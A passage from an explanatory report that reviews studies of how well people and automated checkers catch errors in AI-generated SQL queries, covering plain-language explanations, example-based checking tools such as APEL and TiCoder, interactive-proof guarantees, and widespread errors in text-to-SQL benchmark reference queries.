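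Some people also haven't decided what they mean when they ask. The manager may never have thought about whether "top" means revenue or orders until a system offers both. In that case, no query is right or wrong until the manager chooses a meaning. The benchmarks can't test this well, because their simulated users already know which answer they want. Huo and colleagues acknowledge that real users may start with only vague goals. In the study by Hu and colleagues, participants said that the interpretation panel and result previews helped them choose among the options, which is weak evidence that some people decide what they mean only when they see the alternatives.

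A manager who sees two revenue figures before choosing a definition of revenue may pick the definition that gives the more flattering figure. For figures in official reports, an organisation would do better to fix the definition before anyone runs a query.

For other questions, the system can store the user's answers with the query. A colleague who later reviews the manager's list could not tell from the original wording whether Ana belongs on it. With a note that the manager chose revenue in the financial year and kept ties, the colleague can check the SQL against those choices.

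## Whether people catch wrong queries by reading them

A note of what the manager meant gives a reviewer something to check the SQL against, but the reviewer still has to notice where the two differ. Researchers have seldom measured how often people notice. Most user studies measure something related, such as how many correct answers people end up with, or how well they repair a query they already know is wrong.

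### Checking SQL compared with writing it

Ipeirotis and Zheng compared people who check generated SQL with people who write their own. They recruited 20 analysts and graduate students with SQL skills through a freelancing site and gave them the same 12 BIRD questions about three databases. Ten wrote queries by hand in the editor of Snowflake, a commercial database platform. The other ten used the commercial text-to-SQL product mentioned earlier, which ran on GPT-4o. The product showed each generated query next to the question, and users could edit the SQL before running it. Both groups received hints that named the relevant columns and operations.

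The product's users spent about 31% less time on each question than the people who wrote their own SQL, but they answered 55 of 120 correctly (46%), compared with 77 of 120 (64%) for the other group. With ten people in each group, this gap could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The product also timed out on 11 of one user's 12 questions, and without that person the gap narrows from 18 points to 14. Both groups produced about the same number of correct answers per hour, 4.6 with the product and 4.2 without. The study therefore provides no evidence that reading a model's SQL made people more accurate than writing their own, and does not show whether reading it made them less accurate.

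The wrong answers break down as follows:

| Outcome | Text-to-SQL product | Hand-written SQL |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible result, no warning | 34 | 26 |
| Error message | 11 | 12 |
| Empty result | 5 | 2 |
| No answer | 11 | 1 |
| Unclassified | 4 | 2 |
| Total wrong | 65 | 43 |

Silent errors made up 28% of submissions from the product's users and 22% of those from the other group. People evidently overlook this kind of mistake in their own queries as well as in SQL written by a model.

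One of the questions was "How many authors are named Adam?" Four of the product's ten users submitted a query with a condition like this:

```sql
WHERE author_name LIKE '%Adam%'
```

In SQL, `%` stands for any text, including none, so this condition finds "Adam" anywhere in a name. It counts Douglas Adams and Ansel Adams, and the query returns 39. The reference query omits the first `%`, so it finds only names that begin with "Adam" and returns 21. A reader who compares the condition with the question will find the right column and name, and 39 will look as reasonable as 21 unless they know how many Adams the database contains.

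Even this question had a disputed answer. The reference query counted the author Adam-Troy Castro, but the question's hint, read literally, excluded him. Six people followed the hint and were marked wrong, five of them in the group that wrote its own SQL. If their answers count as correct, the gap between the groups widens to 47% against 68%.

Ipeirotis and Zheng also asked participants to think aloud, and got usable recordings from 11 of them. One user of the product announced, "Okay yes, the query given by the AI is correct", and then added that they would quickly verify it. Such remarks were a poor guide to accuracy:

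| Share of tasks answered correctly | Text-to-SQL product | Hand-written SQL |
|---|---|---|
| User said something positive | 57% | 65% |
| User said nothing positive | 38% | 67% |
| User expressed confusion | 31% | 57% |
| User expressed no confusion | 67% | 88% |

The 19-point difference for positive remarks in the first column could easily be due to chance, since only four of the product's users had usable recordings. Some of the remarks were also about a single step rather than the final answer. Confusion seems to be the more useful signal. If a reviewer sounds confused about a query and then approves it, a second person should probably check it.

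Carelessness doesn't obviously explain the errors. Everyone received $100 whether or not their answers were right. But the product's users spent longer on the questions they got wrong (456 seconds on average) than on those they got right (374 seconds), and they checked the tables and columns on nearly every task.

None of these figures is a catch rate, because the product did not record the model's first query. Suppose the model gets a share *a* of its first queries right. Users spoil a share *b* of those by editing them. They catch a share *c* of the wrong ones, and successfully repair a share *r* of what they catch. The final accuracy is then

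A = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)cr

The published data fit both a catch rate of zero and a catch rate of 54%. A would be 46% if the model got 46% of the queries right and its users changed nothing. It would also be about 46% if the model got 30% right and its users spoiled a tenth of those, caught 54% of the wrong queries and repaired half of the ones they caught.

### Repairing a query known to be wrong

Some researchers tell participants beforehand that a query is faulty. Participants then don't have to notice that it is wrong, so these studies measure how well people can find and repair the fault.

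In *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?*, Sullivan, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave 16 people up to four faulty queries each, with 20 minutes per query. Half the participants had less than a year's experience with SQL, and four had more than six years. They could use ChatGPT for three of the queries and only a search engine for the other. ChatGPT ran GPT-5.4 for most participants and GPT-5.5 for the last three.

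All the queries ran without errors. One was supposed to find customers who had only ever visited petrol stations that stocked their preferred product, but it returned anyone who had visited at least one such station. The same mistake is possible in the shop's database. Suppose the manager asks which customers have had all their orders shipped, and the model writes:

```sql
SELECT DISTINCT customer_id
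FROM orders
WHERE status = 'shipped';
```

This returns customers 1 and 2, Ana and Ben, although Ben cancelled an order. A correct query has to exclude everyone who has an order with any other status:

```sql
SELECT DISTINCT customer_id
FROM orders
WHERE customer_id NOT IN (
  SELECT customer_id FROM orders WHERE status <> 'shipped'
);
```

This returns only Ana. The first query contains the word "shipped" and nothing that contradicts the question, so the reader has to notice that it tests each order separately, while the question is about all of a customer's orders together.

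Participants completed 37 of 59 attempts, ran out of time on 14 and gave up on 8. Of the 37 completed queries, 24 were correct (64.9%). In the other 13 cases, participants knew the original query was wrong but replaced it with another wrong one and considered the task finished.

Participants completed 32 of 43 attempts with ChatGPT and got 23 right. Without it, they completed 5 of 16 and got 1 right. Sullivan and colleagues planned three times as many attempts with ChatGPT as without, and treat the comparison as exploratory.

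They also gave the same four tasks to the models alone, ten times each. Given the task description and the faulty query, GPT-5.4 repaired 90% to 100% of the queries, depending on the task. When it was also given the layout of the tables, it repaired 60% to 100%. GPT-5.5 repaired every query on three tasks and none on the fourth, which was about bonus points that build up over consecutive months. It apparently restarted the count after a month with no record, while the reference query did not. This may be another interpretation of the question rather than an error.

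People who could consult GPT-5.4 therefore did worse than GPT-5.4 did alone, partly because they often didn't give it the information it needed. Participants wrote 60 prompts that contained or referred to SQL, and in 33 of these the model had neither the task description nor the table layout. It could explain what such a query did, but couldn't check whether the query answered the question.

Some participants withheld this information on purpose. Seven prompts asked the model not to give the answer, and five came from undergraduates, several of whom said they wanted to learn. Reviewers at a company would have different aims and could paste everything into the prompt, so the study is better evidence that people struggle with complex SQL than that people and models work badly together.

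Participants struggled mostly with understanding the query. They spent a median of 5.5 minutes making sense of the question, the SQL and the data, and only 1.3 minutes each on making repairs and checking them. When Sullivan and colleagues tested participants' understanding afterwards, 17 of 28 answers were correct. In eight attempts, participants judged a repair the model had proposed before working on their own, much as an overseer would have to judge a finished query.

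*I-Rex* (2026), a paper on a debugger that shows step by step how a SQL query produces its rows, reports a larger study that predates AI assistants. In autumn 2022, the researchers gave students who had just learned SQL two faulty queries, one with two bugs and one with three, without saying how many there were. For each query, the students saw the question, the wrong output and the correct output. The analysis covers the 140 students who gave usable answers to both problems.

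| | Bugs found | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| First query, without debugger | 1.18 of 2 | 20.6 minutes |
| First query, with debugger | 1.13 of 2 | 12.9 minutes |
| Second query, without debugger | 1.85 of 3 | 27.6 minutes |
| Second query, with debugger | 1.91 of 3 | 19.1 minutes |

The students found about 60% of the bugs with or without the debugger. The debugger seems to have saved them about eight minutes per query, but they chose whether to use it, so quicker students may have been keener to try it. Students who found one bug in a query didn't always find the rest, so a reviewer who fixes an obvious mistake may wrongly assume the query is now correct. This could happen with the earlier query that counted clients at the Jesenik branch.

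These students were beginners, and an experienced analyst would probably find more errors. But the students knew each query was wrong and could see the right output, and an overseer has neither advantage.

### Restating a query in plain language

If SQL is hard to read, a system could translate the query back into ordinary language. Edgar Codd, who devised the relational model that SQL databases are based on, proposed this in 1974. Before looking anything up, the system would restate in English what it was about to look for, so that the user could confirm it. Ipeirotis and Zheng treat such a restatement as a complement to showing the SQL.

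The query that wrongly averaged Ana's item prices might be restated as "the average price of the items in Ana's orders". A manager who has never seen SQL could notice that this is about items, when the question was about orders. A restatement of `SELECT SUM(price) FROM items` would be "the total price of all items". Like the query, this doesn't mention cancelled orders, so the manager could still overlook the missing condition.

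The restatement also has to describe what the query does rather than repeat the question. A language model that has seen both could write "what Ana spends on an average order" beneath the faulty query, and the manager would approve the query. Software that builds each sentence from the SQL by fixed rules avoids this risk, though its wording may be stiffer.

Ning, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Model Errors and User Error Discovery and Repair*, tested whether explanations and other aids help. They showed 26 people wrong queries from three older text-to-SQL models. For each query, the software assigned participants one of four methods:

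- They could edit the SQL directly, with no other help.
- In a replica of a tool called DIY, they could read a step-by-step explanation in English, see what each step returned, and swap tables, columns or values using drop-down menus.
- They could look at a diagram of the query made by a tool called SQLVis.
- They could answer a chatbot's questions about the query, using a system called MISP.

| Method | Correct repairs | Mean time for a correct repair |
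|---|---|---|
| Direct editing | 55% | 110 seconds |
| Step-by-step explanation (DIY) | 56% | 111 seconds |
| Diagram (SQLVis) | 60% | 116 seconds |
| Chatbot (MISP) | 53% | 129 seconds |

These differences in accuracy were not statistically significant (p = 0.82). Even so, half of the participants ranked the step-by-step explanation as the most useful method, and 16 of the 26 ranked the chatbot last. A team that chose a review tool by staff preference would pick the explanations, though this study found no evidence that they led to more correct repairs.

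The difficulty of the query mattered much more than the tool. Participants repaired 73% of the easy queries and 30% of the hard ones. They did better on faults confined to one place, such as a wrong value (61%), than on wrong tables (47%), which tend to affect several parts of a query.

Every query in the study was wrong, so these rates again mostly measure how often people repaired a query. Ning and colleagues also excluded the cases, less than 10% of the total, in which someone moved on without changing the query. In some of those cases the person may never have noticed the error, so the analysis leaves out the most useful evidence on whether people catch errors.

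A year later, *SQLucid* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2024) reported much better results for explanations that users can edit. Its system uses a grammar of SQL to turn each query into numbered steps in English. In one example, a user asks about the most popular destination in the first quarter of 2022. One step is "Keep the records where month is January", which shows that the model misread "first quarter", and no step mentions the year. The user changes the step to cover January to March and adds another for 2022. The system then rewrites the SQL and explains the new version. Users can also click on a step to see what it returns, or point at a column's name to find it in the database.

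Tian and colleagues compared SQLucid with DIY and MISP, giving all three the same underlying model and a similar appearance. Thirty people, half of whom had never used SQL, had ten minutes with each tool to answer eight questions from *Spider*.

| | SQLucid | DIY | MISP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions completed, out of 8 | 6.6 | 5.4 | 3.0 |
| Share of completed questions answered correctly | 85% | 67% | 56% |
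| Average confidence in the queries, out of 7 | 6.42 | 5.29 | 3.79 |

With SQLucid, people who had never used SQL got 5.4 questions right on average, almost as many as the experts (5.9). This result is the best evidence that someone can check a query without reading SQL.

### Why one design helped and the others did not

Differences between the two studies may make SQLucid's advantage look larger than it is. In the SQLucid study, the model's first query was right about half the time, so someone who accepted every first query would have scored about 50%, whereas every query that Ning and colleagues used was wrong. The 85% also leaves out questions that people skipped or did not reach. Tian and colleagues did not include direct editing of the SQL, so their study can't show whether an analyst who knows SQL would do better with SQLucid than without it. They were also testing their own system,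 which may have favoured it in ways that are hard to see.

Still, SQLucid clearly beat DIY under the same conditions, even though both explain queries step by step. One likely reason is that SQLucid's users could act on what they noticed. DIY's menus let people replace one column with another but not add a missing condition, so someone who saw that the query ignored the year could not correct it. MISP's users could only answer the system's questions. SQLucid may have raised the repair rate *r* in the earlier formula much more than the catch rate *c*.

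MISP's users rated their confidence at only 3.79 out of 7, so some of them probably doubted a query, could not fix it and submitted it anyway. Tian and colleagues, however, infer from the wrong answers that people using DIY and MISP believed their queries were correct.

SQLucid's users could also check their repairs, because each edit produced a new explanation. Ipeirotis and Zheng note that the tools in the 2023 study gave people little help with checking repairs, and that the study used harder errors than earlier tests of such tools. A person who repairs a query without seeing the effect can easily replace one mistake with another, as happened in 13 attempts in the study by Sullivan and colleagues.

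Seeing the data seems to have mattered less for accuracy. In a follow-up with eight people, Tian and colleagues removed the column highlighting and the results of each step, leaving only the editable text. Accuracy was 81.6% with the text alone and 84.3% with all the features, a negligible difference in so small a group. The extra features mainly saved time, raising the average number of questions completed from 4.9 to 6.4. They also raised confidence much more clearly than accuracy.

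Users were more confident on average with the more accurate tools. This would help someone choose a tool, but not much in judging a single answer. SQLucid's users rated their confidence near the top of the scale, and 15% of the answers they completed were wrong. Tian and colleagues don't report whether users were less confident in the wrong answers.

### Readers who see only an explanation

Many people who ask a model to analyse data never see any code. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, studied ten marketing and sales professionals with no professional experience of programming or data science. Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from 2024, wrote and ran code to analyse 27 weeks of sales data for a fictional television company. Participants saw an explanation of the method and the results, and listed any shortcomings they found.

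Virk and Liu took several steps to make participants critical. Each of the eight tasks carried a highlighted warning that the AI often makes mistakes. Participants had to restate the method in their own words, and the three who performed best received a $6 bonus on top of the $8 payment. Virk and Liu also checked every explanation by hand and corrected any inaccurate descriptions of the code, so any flaws participants missed were not due to misleading text.

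Participants didn't catch any flaw consistently, and all of them missed some serious ones. One task was to find the best price between $800 and $1,200. The explanation showed that the model had tried only $1,000, but only five of the ten participants objected. Another task was to find the combination of prices, advertising and other factors that would maximise sales. The model considered only values within the range the company had already tried, so it could never recommend spending more on advertising than before. Nobody pointed this out, though noticing it takes no technical knowledge.

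The participants, who were marketing professionals, were better at noticing faulty statements than omissions. When the model explained sudden peaks in sales without considering holidays, most of them did not mention the omission. People who read SQL have the same difficulty with missing filters. Some participants also objected to things that were not wrong. One wanted the model to set aside more data for testing than for training, which would usually make its predictions worse.

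In a second survey, Virk and Liu tried two changes with 18 new participants. They split each explanation into labelled steps, and for half of the tasks they also listed two alternatives to each step. On one task, eight of the nine people who saw only the steps noticed that the model had tried a single price, compared with four of the nine who also saw alternatives. But on four other tasks, the people who saw alternatives found the most flaws, even though the alternatives didn't mention those flaws directly. The groups are too small to settle which format is better, but the results show that extra information can distract readers as well as help them.

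These results seem to conflict with SQLucid's, where people who didn't know SQL did well by reading English. The tasks probably account for most of the difference. The *Spider* questions had definite answers, and a user could compare "month is January" with "first quarter" directly. The marketing tasks were open-ended, so people had to imagine what a good analysis would contain and notice what was missing. SQLucid's users could also inspect the data and change a step to see what happened. The marketing staff had only text, and one, a chief marketing officer, complained that "we're just supposed to trust the results".

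Virk and Liu counted any valid shortcoming as a flaw, including results that were hard to interpret, so their figures don't measure how often readers caught wrong answers. A current model would make fewer of these mistakes. But the difficulty readers had in spotting them doesn't depend on which model wrote the analysis, and warnings and payment did not remove it.

### The missing test with planted errors

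To measure a catch rate, researchers have to know which queries are wrong while the participants do not. The simplest way is to plant errors in some of a set of correct queries, mix these with the rest, and ask people to accept or reject each one. This would give both the catch rate and the false alarm rate, which is the share of correct queries that people reject. The false alarm rate matters because a reviewer who rejects every query would have a perfect catch rate. Ipeirotis and Zheng propose such a study as future work, and also suggest hiding the SQL from some participants to test whether seeing it helps.

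Research on ordinary programs has come closer to testing this. In the 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, students judged programs without knowing which were wrong. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) describes a much larger experiment where researchers inserted small bugs into AI-written code for 917 students. The students succeeded in 89.57% of 2,636 sessions. This is encouraging, but the figure covers whole sessions, including those where the model made its own mistakes, so it doesn't give the share of planted bugs that students noticed by reading.

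Planted errors can also make checking look easier than it is. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) reports a test of automatic checks rather than human reviewers. Rule-based checks stopped every planted error of the kind they were designed for, and checks that relied on a model's judgement stopped 70% to 90%. The complete system stopped only 43.7% of the text-to-SQL model's own wrong answers. A planted error usually changes one detail of a correct query, whereas a model that misunderstands the question can write a query that is internally consistent but wrong.

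A study of human reviewers would therefore need to include errors that current models still make, especially missing conditions that the question only implies, alongside the planted ones. Correct queries would also have to be far more common than in the studies so far. About half of the first queries were wrong in the SQLucid study, and all of them were wrong in the three studies of repair. With a system that is right 97% of the time, a reviewer might approve thirty correct queries in a row before seeing a wrong one, and people who expect no errors may read less closely.

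## Checking a query through examples instead of reading it

A person can also judge a query without reading it, by looking at what it returns on a few rows of data. Someone who can't follow a join may still know which customers belong on a list.

An example can expose a fault that even experts overlook in the SQL. *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) discusses a request for the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog. One query finds the first names of cat owners and of dog owners, and returns the names on both lists. This can fail when two students share a first name. If Alice Jones owns a dog and Alice Smith owns a cat, the query returns "Alice", although neither has both pets. Anyone who sees those two records can tell that "Alice" doesn't belong in the answer.

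### How APEL works

Zhong and colleagues built APEL, which asks people about such examples without showing them SQL. First, the language model Codex wrote 4,000 queries for each question. APEL discarded those that failed to run and grouped those that gave the same outputs on 1,000 random databases. The 16 largest groups became the candidates, and each candidate's probability was its share of the samples in those 16 groups.

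Software then looks for a small database on which the candidates disagree. It generates many large random databases and keeps the one with the highest expected information gain, which can also guide clarification questions. It then deletes rows a few at a time, trying not to lose any of that gain, until at most 30 rows are left.

The person sees the question, the rows and up to six different outputs, and picks the correct output or "none of the above". APEL raises the probability of the candidates that produce the chosen output. It asks each person to make up to three such choices, stopping early if one candidate's probability exceeds 90%.

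Suppose the shop's manager asks for each customer and their number of orders, and the model proposes this query with a probability of 0.6:

```sql
SELECT customers.name, COUNT(orders.id)
FROM customers
JOIN orders ON orders.customer_id = customers.id
GROUP BY customers.id, customers.name;
```

The other candidate, with a probability of 0.4, is the same except that it uses `LEFT JOIN`. If every customer has ordered something, both queries return the same list, so the software needs a customer with no orders. It might invent a database in which Ana has one order and Ben has none:

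| Candidate | Output |
|---|---|
| `JOIN` | Ana 1 |
| `LEFT JOIN` | Ana 1, Ben 0 |

The manager only has to decide whether Ben should appear. Say they choose the list that includes him. APEL multiplies each candidate's probability by the chance that a person would give this answer if that candidate were right. At first, it assumes people know the right answer 70% of the time and otherwise pick an option at random. With three options, including "none of the above", the chance of picking the right one is 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8, and the chance of picking any particular wrong one is 0.1. This gives 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 for the left join and 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 for the plain join. The left join's probability becomes 0.32 / 0.38, or about 84%. If a colleague gives the same answer, it rises to about 98%.

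### Results with non-programmers

To test APEL, Zhong and colleagues recruited 11 university students who had never used SQL and were not studying computer science. The students watched a 12-minute tutorial and answered questions about 240 requests from *Spider*. On average, 2.5 students worked on each request, and each saw about two databases of eight rows.

| Difficulty | Codex's first choice | Spider's original annotators | Students using APEL | Right query among the candidates |
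|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 78% | 93% | 83% | 91% |
| Medium | 65% | 78% | 80% | 91% |
| Hard | 43% | 63% | 73% | 92% |
| Extra hard | 36% | 50% | 47% | 69% |
| All | 59% | 75% | 75% | 88% |

The students matched the original annotators, who knew SQL but worked without a model's suggestions and favoured short, plausible queries. The standard for both groups also came from APEL. Two of the researchers answered APEL's questions themselves and corrected the reference query in 61 of the 240 cases. If none of their examples exposed a mistake in an original query, that query would still count as correct, so the annotators' true accuracy may be below 75%.

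One mistake they found was the same as the one in the manager's first query. A reference query for singers and their number of concerts used a plain join, which left out singers who had never given a concert.

Individual students chose the right output only 72% of the time. APEL reached its final accuracy by combining several people's answers with the model's probabilities, so the result doesn't show that a non-programmer working alone would be as reliable.

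### Approving tests for a program

*LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to Python. Its system, TiCoder, has a model write several versions of a function and some possible tests. TiCoder runs every test on every version, and first shows the user the test that divides the versions most evenly. For example, a user might want a function that accepts two runs of lowercase letters joined by an underscore, such as "aa_bb". If some versions also accept "aa_bb_cc", TiCoder asks the user whether the function should accept it, then discards every version that contradicts the answer.

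Fifteen programmers, most of them PhD students, each did three tasks. In each task, they had to find the one correct version among five, and they could run the code. They used a different method each time:

| Method | Tasks answered correctly | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| See all five versions immediately | 40% | 328 seconds |
| First approve or reject two tests | 84% | 284 seconds |
| First supply the outputs for two tests | 64% | 254 seconds |

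Only the improvement from 40% to 84% was statistically significant. Part of it came from having fewer versions to choose from. Correct answers to the tests left three or four, which raised the chance of guessing right from 20% to between 25% and 33%, too little to explain most of the improvement. Participants still examined the remaining code, so the study measures how well examples help people who can read programs, not how well examples replace reading.

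It also shows a risk in proposing an answer. One function had to find the smallest number missing from a list, counting from 0. All participants correctly approved the output 0 for the list 1, 2, 4, 6, but when they had to supply the output, half of them said 3. Some people may therefore approve an output they would not have worked out themselves, and Fakhoury and colleagues warn that participants might not have noticed if the test had wrongly given 3. In another task, however, participants did reject the incorrect tests. APEL reduces the risk by showing several outputs in random order, without indicating which one the model ranks highest.

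A user's wrong answer also does more damage in TiCoder than in APEL. TiCoder permanently discards the correct version, while APEL only lowers its probability, so later answers can raise it again. Fakhoury and colleagues recommend letting users skip a test when they are unsure.

### Which rows to show

DIY, the tool whose step-by-step explanations did not improve repairs in the study by Ning and colleagues, also lets people check a query against data. It gives users a small, relevant part of the database so they can work out the answer by hand (*DIY*, Narechania and colleagues, 2021). If their answer differs from the query's, something is wrong. The tool's designers observed benefits in an exploratory study with 12 people.

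This works only if the sample contains rows on which a wrong query gives a different result from the correct one. If the manager checked the order counts on a sample of the shop's real data that included only Ana and Ben, the plain join would give the correct answer, because only Chloe has no orders. Li, Ou and colleagues (2026) point out in *DPC* that a random sample probably lacks the unmatched rows that distinguish the two kinds of join. APEL can search for such rows because it has several queries to compare, whereas DIY checks only one.

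Students found invented rows confusing when they put the United States in Asia or gave two people the same name. APEL therefore copies values from real data and avoids repeated names if the original database has none, relaxing this rule only when it can't otherwise separate the candidates. But a repeated name would expose a query that wrongly groups orders by name. The limit of 30 rows also hides some faults, as does VeriEQL's limit on table size.

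Kikot, Shulgin and Xu (2026), in *Data-aware candidate selection in NL2SQL translation via small separating instances*, take rows from the real database instead of inventing them. They find the rows that led two queries to different results and keep a few on which the queries still disagree. These rows follow the organisation's unwritten conventions, which invented data can break. But the method only works if the two queries disagree on the current data. For example, if every order so far has had one item, it could not reveal that a query averages item prices instead of order totals.

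### What the person and the model must supply

The person can only choose from the queries the model proposed, however good the examples are. In APEL's test, the right query was among the candidates for 88% of requests, but for only 69% of the hardest ones. Li and colleagues had three models, including GPT-5, write five queries for each BIRD question. The right query was among the five for only 56% to 59% of questions.

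The person also has to know the correct output. In APEL's test, some of the databases required students to add numbers such as 170,115 and 50,456. Some of the questions were also unclear. When students had to count Kyle's friends in a database with two Kyles, some spent a long time guessing what the question meant. The students were interpreting other people's questions, so a manager would probably have less trouble understanding a question they had asked themselves. The manager might be no better at arithmetic, though, so the software should use small, round numbers where possible.

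Models can also struggle to work out the right output. Kikot and colleagues had a 30-billion-parameter model do this for each small database. In one example, only one of two clients had a credit card, but the model concluded that both did in 23% of runs with one row format and 35% with another.

### A mistake that every candidate shares

Comparing candidate queries cannot reveal a fault they all share. Suppose the manager wants to count only orders that customers did not cancel, but neither candidate has a condition on `status`. APEL still presents the question about Ben, and the manager still chooses the list that includes him. The manager answers every question correctly, but the left join becomes the clear favourite, and the manager has approved a query that wrongly counts cancelled orders.

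APEL's search makes this mistake harder to notice because it removes every column that no candidate uses before showing a database. If no candidate mentions `status`, the manager can't see which orders were cancelled.

If all 16 candidates gave the same output on every database, APEL would have no question that could distinguish them. If the manager could see a cancelled order and chose "none of the above", the update rule would leave the relative probabilities of the candidates whose output is on the screen unchanged, because this answer is equally unlikely under each of them. A system used for oversight should treat "none of the above" as a reason to stop and find out what is missing.

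Shared mistakes are likely because the candidates usually come from one model given the same question and table names. Li and colleagues built a system to help correct them. It generates a small database on which the two most common results differ, has a model solve the problem in Python, and selects the query that agrees best with the Python result. With a 7-billion-parameter model on BIRD, the system found the right query for 21.4% of the questions where majority voting chose a wrong one. It also rejected some correct majority choices, so overall accuracy rose only from 46.4% to 47.6%.

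An organisation could reduce the problem by adding candidate queries that the model did not propose. For the shop, software could copy each query and add the condition `status <> 'cancelled'`. The search could then include a cancelled order to distinguish the two versions, and the manager would have to decide whether that order counts. Someone would have to list the shop's common conditions beforehand, but only once.

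### Verifying an answer without seeing how the model got it

In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) argue more generally that people can rely on well-designed checks instead of understanding how a model works. They call this "verifiability without transparency". In an interactive proof, an idea from computer science, a powerful prover tries to convince a much weaker verifier that a claim is true. The verifier does not trust the prover, but asks for details and checks them. In their version, the prover is a language model and the verifier is a person who sometimes makes mistakes.

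The guarantee depends on two numbers. Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a correctly performed check, whatever the model says. Let c be the lowest chance that the person performs the check correctly. A false claim then passes a single check with a probability of at most

p = 1 − c(1 − q)

The person starts with an evidence score of 1 and multiplies it by 1/p after each passed check. They reject the claim if any check fails and accept it once the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the risk they will tolerate of accepting a false claim. Zhang and colleagues prove that the actual risk is then at most δ, even if the model adapts its answers to mislead the person.

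One of their examples is a conference schedule that has to meet 100 requirements, such as not putting a speaker in two rooms at once. If the schedule breaks at least one, a requirement chosen at random will be a broken one at least 1% of the time, so q is 0.99. If the organiser performs 90% of checks correctly, p is 1 − 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.991. Limiting the risk to 5% would take 332 passed checks, so the organiser would do better to check each requirement twice, which takes 200.

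Random checks are far more useful when each one has a good chance of exposing an error. For a claim about the product of two matrices, a known random test catches a wrong answer at least half the time, so five tests reduce the chance of missing one to about 3%, plus an allowance for human mistakes. But each extra check also makes it more likely that the person will reject a true claim by mistake.

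APEL's examples have no such guarantee, because its software chooses them to separate the candidates rather than to expose any possible fault with a known probability. If the software hides the `status` column in every database it shows, a query that wrongly counts cancelled orders will pass every check, so q is 1 and the evidence score never rises.

The manager could get a guarantee for a narrower claim through ordinary audit sampling, by drawing customers at random and comparing their order counts with the shop's paper records. If more than 5% of the counts are wrong, each draw has a more than 5% chance of exposing an error, so the list has less than a 5% chance of passing 59 comparisons without a mismatch. This method requires reliable records and doesn't cover next month's list, but the manager doesn't need to understand the query.

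Zhang and colleagues state that the claim must be definitely true or false and that someone must justify both q and c for the task. An average success rate is not enough to justify c, because a model might present accurate information in a way that makes mistakes more likely. They have not tested whether people can perform the checks reliably. The guarantee also covers only the claim as formalised, so a proof that a query counts all orders correctly would not help a manager who wanted to leave out the cancelled ones.

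They also ran simulations in which one model questioned another without following these rules. On very difficult exam questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 32% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's wrong initial answers unchanged, but only 25% of its right ones. Questioning a model is therefore not enough by itself, especially if the verifier can't tell good answers from bad ones.

### What SQL contributes when nobody reads it

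APEL's users don't need to know that the candidates are in SQL. The formal output still matters because the database engine applies the same rules when it runs a query on eight invented rows and on the shop's eight million records, so it is useful for users to approve the query on the small example. A chat assistant could also say how many orders Ana and Ben have in a small example, but it might use a different method on the full database.

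Formal outputs also make it possible to search for examples automatically. Software can run thousands of candidate queries on thousands of databases, group the queries that behave alike and find the few rows on which the groups differ. Once a person has approved an example, the organisation can keep it as a test. Lahiri lists this as one of TiCoder's benefits. If a colleague later replaces the joins with a view, rerunning the example that includes Ben will show whether customers without orders still appear.

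The text of the query can help even if the user never sees it. Software can compare the columns a query uses with those in its tables and show the manager the message "This count does not use order status." The manager can then say whether cancelled orders should count, without reading the SQL or needing an example that includes a cancelled order.

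## Automatic checkers and the reference queries they rely on

Software can check every query a model writes, which no team of reviewers has time to do. But its results are only as reliable as the standard it applies. In most research, that standard is a benchmark's reference query, and many of these human-written queries are wrong.

### Errors in the benchmarks

Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, examined 498 questions from BIRD Mini-Dev, the set later used to test ReViSQL, and the 121 questions in one version of Spider 2.0 that had public reference queries. They found errors in 263 of the BIRD questions (52.8%) and 76 of the Spider 2.0 questions (62.8%). They sorted the errors into four patterns, and one question can fit several.

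| Pattern | Example | BIRD | Spider 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The query does not match the question's logic | The question excludes the two limits of a range, but the query uses `BETWEEN`, which includes them | 77 | 37 |
| The query misreads the data or the table layout | An event's budget is spread over several rows, but the query does not add them up | 152 | 44 |
| The query or hint relies on wrong domain knowledge | The question is about grades 1 to 12, but the query uses a "K-12" figure, which includes kindergarten | 28 | 9 |
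| The question is ambiguous | "Doctor's diagnosis" could mean a column in either of two tables | 78 | 18 |

The audit began with an agent built on OpenAI's o3 model, which took each question and its reference query, ran up to 30 steps of tests on the database, and wrote a report. Two of the researchers then independently checked every error the agent reported, and all four discussed any disagreements. Finally, they looked for similar errors elsewhere in the same databases, and for BIRD they added 161 faulty examples that SQL experts at Arcwise had already found by hand. They did not check every question for which the agent reported no error, so they may have missed some errors.

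Jin and colleagues tested how much this affects published scores by drawing 100 BIRD questions at random, correcting 48 of them, and rerunning 16 open-source systems. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to joint first. MAC-SQL rose from 14th to fifth, while OpenSearch-SQL fell from second to 11th.

Some of CHESS's gain came from correcting reference queries that counted duplicates because they lacked `DISTINCT`. CHESS had included the keyword, so execution match had marked its correct queries as wrong. Another system, CodeS, left out `DISTINCT` on two of the same questions and got credit for making the same mistake as the annotators. CodeS's score fell from 56% to 52% after the corrections.

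It is clearer that the results changed than by how much. With 100 questions, each answer is worth one percentage point, so chance could account for some changes in rank. The researchers also reworded 19 questions and corrected the hints for 17, so some of the questions the systems answered were clearer than the originals.

BIRD's training data has similar problems. Zhu and colleagues audited about 2,500 of its questions for ReViSQL and found at least one error in 61.1% of them. The reference query was wrong in 52.1%, the question was flawed in 26.2% and the hint was wrong in 18.2%. One question, for example, was about tweets with over 1,000 likes, but its reference query had the condition `Likes > 10`.

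A model can learn such mistakes. When Zhu and colleagues trained a model on the uncorrected data, it used `DISTINCT` correctly in only 5 of the 30 problems that required it.

### What the error rates imply about expert review

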